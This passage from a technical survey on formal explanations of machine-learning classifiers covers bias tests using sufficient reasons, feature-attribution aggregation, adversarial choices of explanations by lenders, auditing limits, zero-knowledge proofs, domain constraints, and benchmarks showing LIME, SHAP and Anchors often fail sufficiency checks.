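Partial lists matter most when someone suspects discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. Protected features are those the decision maker should not use, such as gender or ethnicity. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it (their term for an abductive explanation) contains at least one protected feature.

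If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, its values determine the decision whatever values the protected features take, so the decision is unbiased. Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, the unprotected features together determine it, and removing the unnecessary ones leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

Suppose home ownership is a protected feature. B's refusal is biased because its only sufficient reason is "low income and not a homeowner", and B would get the loan if B owned a home. A's refusal is unbiased because "high debt" is sufficient on its own, so A would be refused with or without a home.

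A decision can be biased even if no single protected feature appears in all of its sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also pass an entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich town. His two sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich town". Changing only his gender or only his home town would not affect his admission, but changing both would. The decision is therefore biased, and checking one protected feature at a time would miss it.

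A second theorem concerns the whole model, which is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth show that a single sufficient reason containing a protected feature proves the model is biased, even if the decision it explains is not. A's explanation "low income and not a homeowner" is an example. It is minimal, so low income alone does not force refusal, and the forest must approve someone with a low income. That person must own a home, since the forest refuses everyone with a low income and no home. The forest would refuse the same person without the home. A's letter could therefore reveal the forest's bias, but only if the bank sends that explanation rather than one of the other two.

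The deletion algorithm can serve as a test for bias if it tests the protected features before all others. It then keeps at least one of them exactly when the decision is biased. With home ownership tested first, B's explanation still includes it and A's never does. An auditor checking a particular decision for bias should ask for this order. But the same order removes the evidence about the forest from A's letter, so an auditor of the whole model needs more than one explanation per applicant.

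The test depends on which features are marked as protected. Darwiche and Hirth's examples include zip code, which can stand in for ethnicity. If nobody marks zip code as protected, a decision that depends on it passes as unbiased. The theorem about the whole model also covers every combination of feature values, so the biased decision may involve a combination that no real person has.

### Giving all the reasons, or a score for each feature

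One remedy is to report all the sufficient reasons in one statement, which Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason. For A, the complete reason is "high debt, or low income together with either no long employment or no home". They would let the bank say "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason. The bank could tell B, "We refused you because you have a low income and do not own a home", but it could not tell A, "We refused you because of your high debt", since A's other features were also enough for refusal. It could say that, even with a good income, A would have been refused because of high debt, since debt would then be the only sufficient reason.

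Darwiche and Ji give a formula for the complete reason behind a decision tree's prediction. The formula's size is at most a fixed multiple of the tree's, even when it represents thousands of separate reasons. A program can use it to answer many questions, including whether the decision is biased, without listing the reasons. For a forest, the program would first have to convert the model into a suitable form. Unless P = NP, no conversion method can be fast for every forest, because checking sufficiency is easy in that form but hard for forests.

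Another remedy is to turn the list of explanations into a score for each feature. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with a loan model that approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old borrowing for education, with a credit score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank, qualifies on all three grounds. If the lender cites only age and purpose, the applicant cannot tell whether the credit score mattered, even though the score alone was enough for approval and age alone was not.

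They propose three scores, which give different results for A:

| Score | How it works | Income | Debt | Employment | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | Number of explanations containing the feature | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | The same, but an explanation with k features counts 1/k | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Responsibility | 1/k for the shortest explanation containing the feature | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

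Income ranks highest under the first method, ties with debt under the second, and ranks below debt under the third. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey independently developed two of these scores in 2023 and called them "formal feature attribution". Their plain version corresponds to Holler-Packel and their weighted version to Deegan-Packel.

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the three scores is the only one to satisfy a particular list of reasonable requirements. All three give zero to any feature that appears in no explanation, which SHAP does not always do. Choosing a score therefore means choosing a list of requirements, and a bank could pick whichever score ranks its preferred feature first.

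If a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it, the scores also cannot be shares of a fixed total. Suppose a decision has a single explanation, "high debt", and debt scores 100%. If another decision has two separate explanations, "high debt" and "low income", debt must still score 100%, and by symmetry so must income, which makes the total 200%.

In tests on compas models built to hide their reliance on race from heuristic methods, LIME ranked race first for none of the defendants and SHAP for 42%, while the three new scores did so for at least 84%. Such scores could help an auditor who has the model and can compute all the explanations, but this takes a lot of computing time, even for single trees, as Darwiche and Ji's time-outs show. The scores also lose much of the guarantee that made each explanation useful. Under Holler-Packel, A's debt and lack of a home both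 score 1, although high debt forces refusal by itself and the lack of a home does not. A responsibility score of 1 shows that a feature is enough by itself, but a score of ½ doesn't identify the other feature it needs.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations computed after a decision are unsuitable when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot contest, whereas a company that sells a skin cancer tool wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it.

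They argue that the bank can find one without falsifying anything, because a complicated model contains no single true reason. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the model. For SHAP and some other methods, it also chooses the reference data that the program compares the applicant with. Bordt and colleagues show that these choices can change the explanation. For one person and one boosted model, SHAP put heavy weight on the first feature, while an attribution based on DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, gave the most weight to the ninth. In a toy example with two groups of people, changing SHAP's reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. On diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model.

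These experiments used heuristic methods, and requiring a proof of correctness leaves the bank less freedom in choosing an explanation. Ordinary abductive explanations need no reference data, though probabilistic ones again require a choice of population. The bank also could not give A "no long employment" as the explanation, because the forest approves some people without long employment, and one such person would refute the claim. Bordt and colleagues hold that an examiner generally has no standard for calling one plausible explanation more correct than another. The formal definitions provide a standard for rejecting false explanations, which benefits applicants.

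Proving that several explanations are correct gives no reason to prefer one of them, so someone still has to choose. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset. There could be far fewer contrastive explanations, since a single one, such as "income", might cover dozens of counterfactuals, but a proof of correctness would not help anyone choose among those either.

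The bank also still chooses the model, and that choice affects which explanations are available. On the German credit data, a boosted model was 76% accurate and logistic regression 74%, but fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the boosted model also worked for logistic regression. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found many single-feature counterfactuals for a linear model and none for a similarly accurate random forest. Their search was random and could have missed some, whereas a solver could prove that none exist. But the proof would apply only to the model the bank had picked, and the bank had perhaps picked it because its explanations were harder to contest.

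Their last argument is that explanations are redundant for an outside examiner. An examiner must be able to run the model to check an explanation, and can then test the model directly for discrimination. B's case supports this, because an examiner who changes "not a homeowner" to "homeowner" and runs the forest again sees the bias without any explanation. Finding out whether a large forest ever makes a biased decision is harder, because trial runs can miss a rare case. An examiner who has the full model can use a solver to search the entire feature space for two applicants who differ only in home ownership and get different decisions. The logical methods are still valuable here, but the examiner needs them for a proof about the forest rather than an explanation of one applicant's refusal.

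Bordt and colleagues suggest that much of their criticism would not apply to models simple enough to read, though they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties have opposing interests. The counts for compas support this suggestion. If a court published a tree like the compas one, defendants could work out every explanation of their own decisions, and most would find only one or two.

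### What outsiders can check without the model

Banks rarely publish their models. Rejected applicants could instead pool their letters, as Bessie and Clive did by accident, and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many letters the applicants would need.

Here, an explanation is a region around the applicant together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. In an abductive explanation, the region contains everyone who shares the listed values, and the rule is that they all get the same decision. An explanation counts as bad if its rule is wrong for more than a share γ (gamma) of the people in its region. The auditor sees a random sample of people, with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how many explanations are bad.

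The crucial quantity is λ (lambda), the share of the population in the smallest region. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the auditor can succeed with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the margins of error allowed for the threshold γ and for the final estimate. Halving the smallest region roughly doubles the second term. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in general. For any auditing method, some model and set of explanations will make it fail at least a third of the time if the sample is much smaller than 1/λ.

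A simpler calculation shows why a wrong explanation is hard to detect when it covers a small region. In the tests of explanations with ranges, ordinary ranges covered 0.39% of the feature space on the liver disorder data, and the widest possible ranges covered 4.20%. Suppose patients are evenly distributed across the space and a supposed explanation is wrong for 5% of the people it covers. A group would then need about 5,100 records on average to find a counterexample with ordinary ranges, and about 480 with the widest. If an explanation gives an exact weight instead of a range, it may cover nobody else in the sample, which would make comparison impossible.

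The lower limit assumes that some feature, such as weight, varies continuously, so it does not apply to the loan forest, which has only sixteen kinds of applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. Auditing is hardest when there are many features. In one of their examples, a linear explanation like LIME's must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum is less than one person in a billion.

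They conclude that a group of applicants without access to the model can never guarantee that the explanations are sound, that an auditor needs greater access, and that passing such an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. In A's letter, for example, "high debt" is true of everyone it covers, so no number of pooled letters would contradict it, and none of those checks would reveal that the bank had left out home ownership.

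### Cryptographic proofs about a confidential model

Cryptography can let applicants check explanations while the model stays secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this, designed in response to the argument by Bordt and colleagues. Before handling any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one model without revealing that model. With each decision, it sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify that the committed model produced the decision and that an agreed program computed the explanation from the same model, without disclosing anything else about the model. The bank therefore cannot use one model to decide and another to explain.

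The system uses versions of LIME, which samples random points around the applicant. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, so the bank cannot choose samples that suit it. In tests with neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Yadav and colleagues also tested random forests.

The cryptographic proof establishes that LIME ran correctly on the right model, but not that its output is faithful to the model. An applicant could receive a valid proof of an explanation that also fits someone the bank approved. A logical proof guarantees that the explanation is faithful to a model, but not that the bank used that model, so an applicant needs both kinds of proof.

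Combining them should be easy for some claims and hard for others. To prove that A could get the loan by changing income and debt, the bank only has to run the committed forest on one suitable applicant inside the zero-knowledge proof. Proving that "high debt" forces refusal requires ruling out every counterexample. Zero-knowledge proofs work for any claim that has evidence a program can check quickly. A program can check sufficiency directly for a single tree, but the check is coNP-complete for forests. Some true claims about forests therefore probably have no short evidence, although a solver's record of its deductions may be short enough in practice.

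The bank's freedom to choose the model is harder to restrict. *ZKBoost* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to the training of XGBoost models. A bank could use such a proof to show that its hidden model came from a stated training procedure, but the bank would still have chosen the procedure and the data.

Commitments could, however, stop the bank from choosing explanations case by case. In the system by Yadav and colleagues, the model's owner can commit to the settings of the explanation program as well as to the model. For abductive explanations, those settings would include the feature order. A regulator could also ask for a proof that changing home ownership would not have changed the decision, which would answer the question about bias directly. Because home ownership is a single yes/no feature, this takes only two runs of the committed forest. The bank could give such a proof to A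 but not to B.

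## Why a correct explanation of a model may not describe the world

A proof can show that an explanation is true of a model. But doctors and loan applicants usually want to know about the patient or the loan, and the model may be wrong about either. The best-known example comes from a hospital study.

### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model was a set of readable rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The researchers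 decided against using the most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern and nobody could see what else it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model added up separate effects, each depending on one or two features, so a doctor could look at every effect as a graph. In this model, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. Because the effect had its own graph, experts could find it and correct or remove it before anyone used the model.

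A tree-based model trained on such records would probably learn the pattern too. Suppose it gave a 40-year-old with asthma a low risk, and a program proved that having asthma and being under 50 was enough to guarantee that prediction. This explanation would describe the model correctly, and a lung specialist who read it would realise that something was wrong with the model. But a reader who took it as a fact about asthma might send the patient home without the intensive care that had kept earlier asthma patients alive.

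The specialist can catch the error only if they already know that asthma is dangerous. If hospital treatment had produced a false pattern that matched what doctors expect, the proof would have been just as valid, and doctors would have had no reason to question the pattern.

### Inputs that no real person has

An abductive explanation can be longer than real cases require, because it has to hold even for impossible inputs. Applicant B's explanation, for example, is "low income and not a homeowner". Suppose nobody with a low income in the bank's region owns a home. Then "low income" alone explains B's refusal, because everyone with a low income also lacks a home and the forest refuses them all. A rule that excludes impossible inputs, as this one does, is called a domain constraint.

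Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, worked out a general method that keeps the formula for sufficiency but restricts x from the whole feature space to the possible inputs. They prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is sufficient under the constraints, so the shortest explanation under the constraints is never longer than the shortest ordinary one.

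One of Gorji and Rubin's examples is a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, based on data from 6,945 patients. Age enters the tree as seven yes/no features, one for each age band, so the feature space includes patients who belong to no age band or to several. For one patient, the path through the tree lists five conditions, and the ordinary abductive explanation has four, including "not in the sixth age band" and "not in the seventh". Adding the constraint that everyone belongs to exactly one band allows "in the first age band" to replace both. The new explanation has three conditions but applies to fewer people, because it covers one age band instead of five. Both explanations are correct, and Gorji and Rubin offer no rule for choosing between them.

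Constraints have the opposite effect on contrastive explanations. Without the constraint, B could get the loan by changing either income or home ownership alone. Under the constraint, no homeowner has a low income, so B cannot change home ownership alone, and "income" is the only contrastive explanation left. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that a contrastive explanation under constraints always contains an ordinary one, and that the hitting-set relation between abductive and contrastive explanations still holds.

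Their program also finds constraints automatically by searching for short if-then rules that no record in the training data breaks, such as "if someone is a husband, they are married". The table shows the average number of features in the smallest explanations of boosted-tree predictions, with and without these rules.

| Dataset | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
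|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| compas (reoffending) | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| lending | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| recidivism | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The contrastive columns matter most to applicants. Changing one feature was enough to alter every lending decision when the rules were left out, but it took two on average when they were included. Many of the single changes would therefore have produced an applicant who broke a pattern in the data, and advice based on such a change may be impossible to follow.

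The shorter explanations are only as reliable as the rules used to shorten them. Some rules are true by definition, such as the rule that husbands are married, but others may hold only by accident in the data. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts a high income for anyone who is married and a low income for other men. They use the rule that a man living outside a family is separated, which is true of the six people in their sample table. Given this rule, "male and living outside a family" is sufficient for a low-income prediction, so the explanation omits marital status. But a married man who lives apart from his wife also fits this description, and the model predicts a high income for him.

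The program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, and on average they held for more than 99% of new cases. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of people, the average person breaks 20 of them. Most of these failures do no harm, because an explanation depends on only a few rules. Yu and colleagues provide an algorithm that identifies these few by removing rules one at a time and keeping those the proof needs. The bank could then tell B, "We refused you because of your low income, assuming that nobody with a low income owns a home." B could dispute that assumption by pointing to a neighbour who has a low income, owns a home and got the loan.

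Constraints can also hide bias. With home ownership as a protected feature, B's refusal failed Darwiche and Hirth's test. The constraint removes home ownership from B's only sufficient reason, so the refusal now passes. Whoever writes the constraints can therefore influence the result of an audit. The use of constraints has already led to a dispute over one explanation program.

### Guarantees about past cases only

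Another way to ignore impossible inputs is to make claims only about people in the records. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2019) develops this approach for credit decisions. A typical explanation might be that the model predicted default for all 500 past applicants with less than five years of credit history. The method needs only the model's past predictions, so it works for any kind of model. Rudin and Shaposhnik call the result a summary-explanation because it can be true even if the model doesn't use the length of the credit history.

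To find the shortest such rule, the program looks for the smallest set of conditions that fits the applicant and excludes everyone who received the opposite prediction. It then loosens the thresholds to cover as many past cases as possible. If Bessie's approval is in the bank's records, Clive can't receive an explanation that also fits her.

Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on 9,871 home-equity loan applications in data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. Across eight kinds of model, including random forests and boosting, the rules had 2.1 conditions on average, and at least 95% had no more than three. The average rule covered 1,020 past applicants, but about a tenth of the rules covered 29 or fewer.

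A rule that fits every past applicant may still fail for the next one. If a rule has no exceptions among n randomly chosen people it covers, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails for at most about 3/n of all such people. That is 0.3% for a rule covering 1,020 people, but 10% for one covering 29. The real risk may be higher, because the program chose each rule for having no exceptions in the data. The calculation also assumes that future applicants will resemble past ones. If a bank's records contain no low-income homeowners, "low income" may explain B's refusal without exception in those records but fail when a low-income homeowner applies.

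A proof about the whole feature space has neither weakness, since it covers the neighbour whether or not anyone like them has applied before. However, the explanation has to be longer.

### Certain class, uncertain model

Even a proof that covers every input may leave out information a decision maker needs. As we saw with the iris model, an abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, published in June 2026, measures this gap for boosted trees and proposes a way to close it.

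The formula 1/(1 + e^(−S)) converts a boosted model's total score S into its confidence in the positive class. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%. The paper defines an explanation's minimum confidence threshold as the score closest to the cut-off among all inputs that share the feature values listed in the explanation. For one person in the adult dataset, the model was 98% confident, but the five features in the ordinary abductive explanation guaranteed only 51% confidence.

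The remedy changes one step of the deletion algorithm. For a positive prediction, the program releases a feature, calculates the lowest possible score, and drops the feature only if that score is at least a chosen minimum. Setting the minimum to zero gives an ordinary abductive explanation. The algorithm still needs only one pass, because fixing more features can never reduce the lowest possible score.

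For the person in the adult dataset, requiring at least half the original score produced an explanation with six features and a guaranteed confidence of 89%. It left out age and occupation, which were in the original list, and added working hours, capital losses and marital status, so the program could not have found it just by adding features. The table gives the averages for 100 positive predictions from each of four datasets.

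| Dataset | Model's confidence in the case | Ordinary explanation: guaranteed confidence | Features | With half-score minimum: guaranteed confidence | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic (telescope signals) | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 77% | 4.4 |
| adult (income) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 79% | 5.6 |
| mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 97% | 6.0 |
| spambase (spam email) | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 83% | 17.5 |

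Ordinary explanations often cover inputs that the model can hardly classify. Better guarantees usually required more features, but in 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and the class, the program found a stronger explanation of the same length.

The guaranteed figures may be too low for real people, because the search covers the whole feature space and the lowest score may come from a combination of features that no real person could have. They may also overstate how often the predictions are right, because the percentages come from the model's own scores, and the paper does not report checking whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. For example, a model trained on the pneumonia records could be guaranteed to give 95% confidence to the wrong prediction that a patient with asthma is at low risk.

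### Features that help a prediction without bearing on the outcome

Asthma was associated with survival in the pneumonia records, but a model can also depend on a feature that has no association with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to take age into account to detect an unusually high reading. They call a feature like age a suppressor variable.

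With made-up blood pressure readings, the example might look like this:

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 120 | 140 |
| Older patients | 140 | 160 |

Suppose the four groups are equally large. Then half of the younger patients and half of the older ones are ill, so age alone gives no information about the disease. But a younger patient with a reading of 140 is ill, while an older patient with the same reading is healthy. A small decision tree that tests both age and the reading classifies every patient correctly.

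For a younger patient with a reading of 140, the tree's only abductive explanation is "younger, with a reading of 140", because neither value alone guarantees the prediction. "Age" is also a contrastive explanation, because the tree would classify an older patient with the same reading as healthy. Both explanations are true of the tree, but a doctor might wrongly conclude from them that youth increases the risk of the disease, or that the patient will be safer in a few years. Domain constraints would not remove age from the explanations, because all four combinations in the table occur in real patients.

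Haufe and colleagues show that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressor variables. They do not analyse abductive explanations, but the blood pressure tree shows that these can do the same. They also argue that the usual tests of faithfulness can't detect the problem. These tests remove a feature and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Without age, the tree's accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%, so the test would confirm that age is important. Choosing a simpler model doesn't help either, because the blood pressure tree is already about as simple as a model can be.

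Suppressor variables also complicate audits. If age were a protected feature, Darwiche and Hirth's test would classify the younger patient's diagnosis as biased, because changing age alone would change the diagnosis. Yet the tree diagnoses the disease in the same share of younger and older patients and makes no mistakes in either group. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected feature to correct another measurement. An auditor has to know how the data were generated to find out whether it does, and a proof about the model doesn't contain that information.

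Supporters of formal explanations can fairly reply that they never claimed these explanations describe a disease. Haufe and colleagues accept that counterfactuals are relevant to changing a model's output, which may be all a loan applicant wants. Their criticism applies when someone uses an explanation to choose a treatment, make a scientific discovery or judge whether a model's reasoning is sound. These are common reasons to want an explanation in medicine.

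### What a sufficient reason implies about acting

Loan applicants may want to use an explanation as advice, but even a correct explanation can be bad advice. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, describes a bank that grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30% of income, and people with more than a million in savings rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan. A model trained on the bank's records could learn to approve anyone who has one, and "has a safety deposit box" would be a correct sufficient reason for the model's prediction. But renting a box wouldn't give an applicant the income or savings that the bank requires.

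If the bank let the model decide who gets loans, people could get one by renting a box, even though this has no effect on their ability to repay.

Beckers also shows an advantage of abductive explanations, which must hold whatever happens to the other features. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, which brings the total to 250,000, enough for a loan. In one sense, the income and the initial deposit are sufficient, because together they determine the savings. An applicant who hears this might decide that the savings are no longer needed and spend 20,000 of them. The total would fall to 150,000, and the bank would refuse the loan. An abductive explanation such as "savings of 45,001" rules out this misunderstanding because it guarantees approval at any income.

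Contrastive explanations offer no such protection, because they assume that everything else stays fixed. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000. If the savings stayed the same, the income would have to rise to just over 100,000. In reality, a higher income also increases savings, so just over 85,000 is enough. "Income" is a correct contrastive explanation either way, but someone who calculates the necessary raise from the bank's formula alone will overestimate it by 15,000.

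Beckers proposes that explanations also state which features people must leave alone. The bank could tell this applicant that an income just above 85,000 would be enough, provided they keep saving as before. To give such advice, the bank needs a causal model, which describes how changing one feature affects the others. Beckers assumes a complete and exact causal model and acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain. If no feature affected any other, the different meanings of "sufficient" would coincide and the bank would not need a causal model. But income and savings are clearly not causally independent.

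An abductive explanation can reliably show what won't work, even without a causal model of how the features affect one another. Applicant A will be refused while the debt stays high, provided the bank keeps the same forest.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The bank could also have chosen a different forest. Suppose tree 3 approved anyone with a good income or long employment, instead of anyone with a good income or a home. The new forest would decide differently only for the few applicants exactly like B, who have low debt and long employment but neither a good income nor a home. It would approve them, while the old forest refuses them. If half of the past applicants like B repaid their loans, the two forests are equally accurate on the bank's records.

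B's proved explanation, "low income and not a homeowner", is true of the old forest but false of the new one, which approves B because of "low debt and long employment". Both forests refuse applicant A, but the explanation that mentions home ownership no longer holds, because the new forest doesn't use that feature. A bank worried about discrimination could therefore have avoided using home ownership without losing accuracy, but a proof about the old forest would not reveal this.

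On real credit data from FICO, Rudin and Shaposhnik found that eight kinds of model had similar average accuracy, from 70.7% to 72.6%, but made different predictions for individual applicants. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two models disagree. Random forests averaged 72.2% and boosting 72.6%. When there are only two possible outcomes, exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong, so two models with those accuracies could disagree about as few as 0.4% of applicants or as many as 55%.

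Two models can also make the same decision for different reasons. For example, the counterfactuals that Bordt and colleagues found for German credit applicants often changed the decision of only one of two similarly accurate models.

Formal methods could help B if the bank disclosed both forests. A solver can search for an applicant whom one forest approves and the other refuses. If there is none, the solver can prove that the forests always agree. For these two forests, it would return someone exactly like B. B could then ask the bank why it chose the forest that refuses such people, and the bank would have to answer with evidence about who repays.

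## Benchmarks: how often other explanations fail the formal test

Formal explanations would add little if the heuristic methods LIME, SHAP and Anchors nearly always gave reasons that guarantee the prediction. Since 2019, researchers have used solvers to measure how often these methods do so.

### Searching for a counterexample

The usual test uses a solver to look for an input that has the feature values listed in a heuristic explanation but gets a different prediction. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) illustrates this with a small boosted model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by its having no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset has none of these either, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so the four listed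 features don't guarantee the prediction "reptile".

A formal explanation of the same prediction is "no feathers, no milk, no fins and no legs, but a backbone and a tail". The model has one tree per class, and each tree tests a single feature. With those six values fixed, the other six classes all score −0.0537 or lower. Reptile's tree tests whether the animal is venomous and gives at least −0.0445 either way, so the model predicts reptile whatever the animal's other features are.

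For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained XGBoost models on five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. They explained the prediction for every distinct case and passed each explanation to a solver. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) added results for SHAP. The table shows how often the solver found a counterexample.

| Dataset | Cases | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
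|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| german (credit) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

Some explanations that passed still listed features they didn't need. On the german data, this was true of all the SHAP explanations that passed.

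The low failure rates on lending probably reflect a simple model. Its shortest sufficient explanations averaged 1.4 of nine features, and Anchors listed 1.3. On german, the shortest sufficient explanations averaged 6.3 of 21 features, while Anchors listed only 2.2.

An explanation fails the formal test if it has a single exception anywhere in the feature space, so a failure rate of 99.7% does not mean that the explanations were wrong about 99.7% of people. An explanation that lists two of 21 features covers at least 524,288 combinations of the other 19, and the only exception may be one that no real person has. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges this objection and notes that later tests with domain constraints gave less negative results on average.

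The test also requires a guarantee that only Anchors, of the three methods, is designed to approximate. LIME and SHAP score features, with no claim that the top ones are sufficient. To test LIME, the researchers had it select as many features as a formal explanation contained, then checked whether those features guaranteed the prediction. The high failure rates show that people shouldn't read LIME's top features as a sufficient reason for the prediction, but not that its weights are wrong.

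### Counting the exceptions

By default, Anchors looks for rules that hold for at least 95% of the inputs they cover, and it reports an estimate of this share, called the rule's precision. Because these rules can have exceptions, a single counterexample doesn't refute the claimed precision, though a count of all the exceptions can.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, estimated what fraction of the inputs that match a rule get the predicted class. They used a solver that approximates how many inputs satisfy a formula. Their models were small neural networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, which are easy to translate into logic, and they did not test trees.

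Anchors reported an average precision of about 99% for 300 predictions from each of three datasets. When Narodytska and colleagues measured precision by counting the inputs each rule covered, it was lower by an average of 34 percentage points on adult, 25 on recidivism and 13 on lending. A typical "99%" rule about income therefore held for only about 65% of the inputs it covered. The gaps shrank to 20, 21 and 8 points when they counted only similar inputs, meaning those that differed from the original case in at most half of the features outside the rule.

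Part of the gap arises because Anchors and the solver assume different populations. Anchors estimates precision on artificial inputs modelled on the training data, so common values appear more often, while the solver counts every combination of values equally. Both figures can be correct, but a loan officer who sees only "99%" can't tell which population it describes.

### Measurements since 2025

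Recent tests on neural networks have also found that most Anchors explanations are insufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which tested 100 images from each of three standard collections, 25% of the explanations were sufficient for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photographs of animals and vehicles. The proofs covered only images within a set distance of the original, so the failures weren't caused by bizarre images far from it. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), fewer than 20% of Anchors explanations were sufficient on every benchmark.

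In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) tested explanations of tree ensembles by looking for pairs that give different predictions but could both apply to the same input. The test needs only the explanations and any domain constraints. Because a model gives each input only one class, at least one explanation in each such pair must be insufficient. Bessie and Clive ran into this problem. Siala and colleagues found such conflicts for every dataset and model they tested, including random forests and XGBoost. Their results confirm that the problem persists but don't include a failure rate to compare with those from 2019.

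*Extending XReason* (2025) compares how different methods rank the features of models trained on records of network attacks. The rank correlation with the formal method averaged 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper treats the formal ranking as 100% correct, so any method that measures importance differently will score badly.

The other benchmarks share this weakness to some extent, because they all use the formal definition of a good explanation. Much of the work also comes from people who develop formal methods. For example, Marques-Silva or Ignatiev is an author of every study described so far that tested LIME, SHAP or Anchors on trees by looking for counterexamples or conflicts. Anyone can check a counterexample, such as the toad, by running the model on it. Readers may still disagree that an explanation should have no exceptions.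 The programs that compute formal explanations have also had errors.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for caring about rare exceptions. It examines what an explanation reveals about a model that the reader knows only to be a decision tree. A rule without exceptions is always informative, but a rule with exceptions is not if the tree can be any size, because all the exceptions could lie in a small region around the applicant. Limiting the tree's size makes even rules with exceptions informative. An applicant who knows that the bank uses a small tree can therefore learn more from such a rule than one who knows nothing about the tree's size.

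### The dispute over Shapley values

Besides failing tests of sufficiency, SHAP can give misleading scores even when they are exact, as the three-feature tree in *Logic-Based Explainability* illustrated. These scores are known in game theory as Shapley values. Critics call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of the decision, and irrelevant otherwise.

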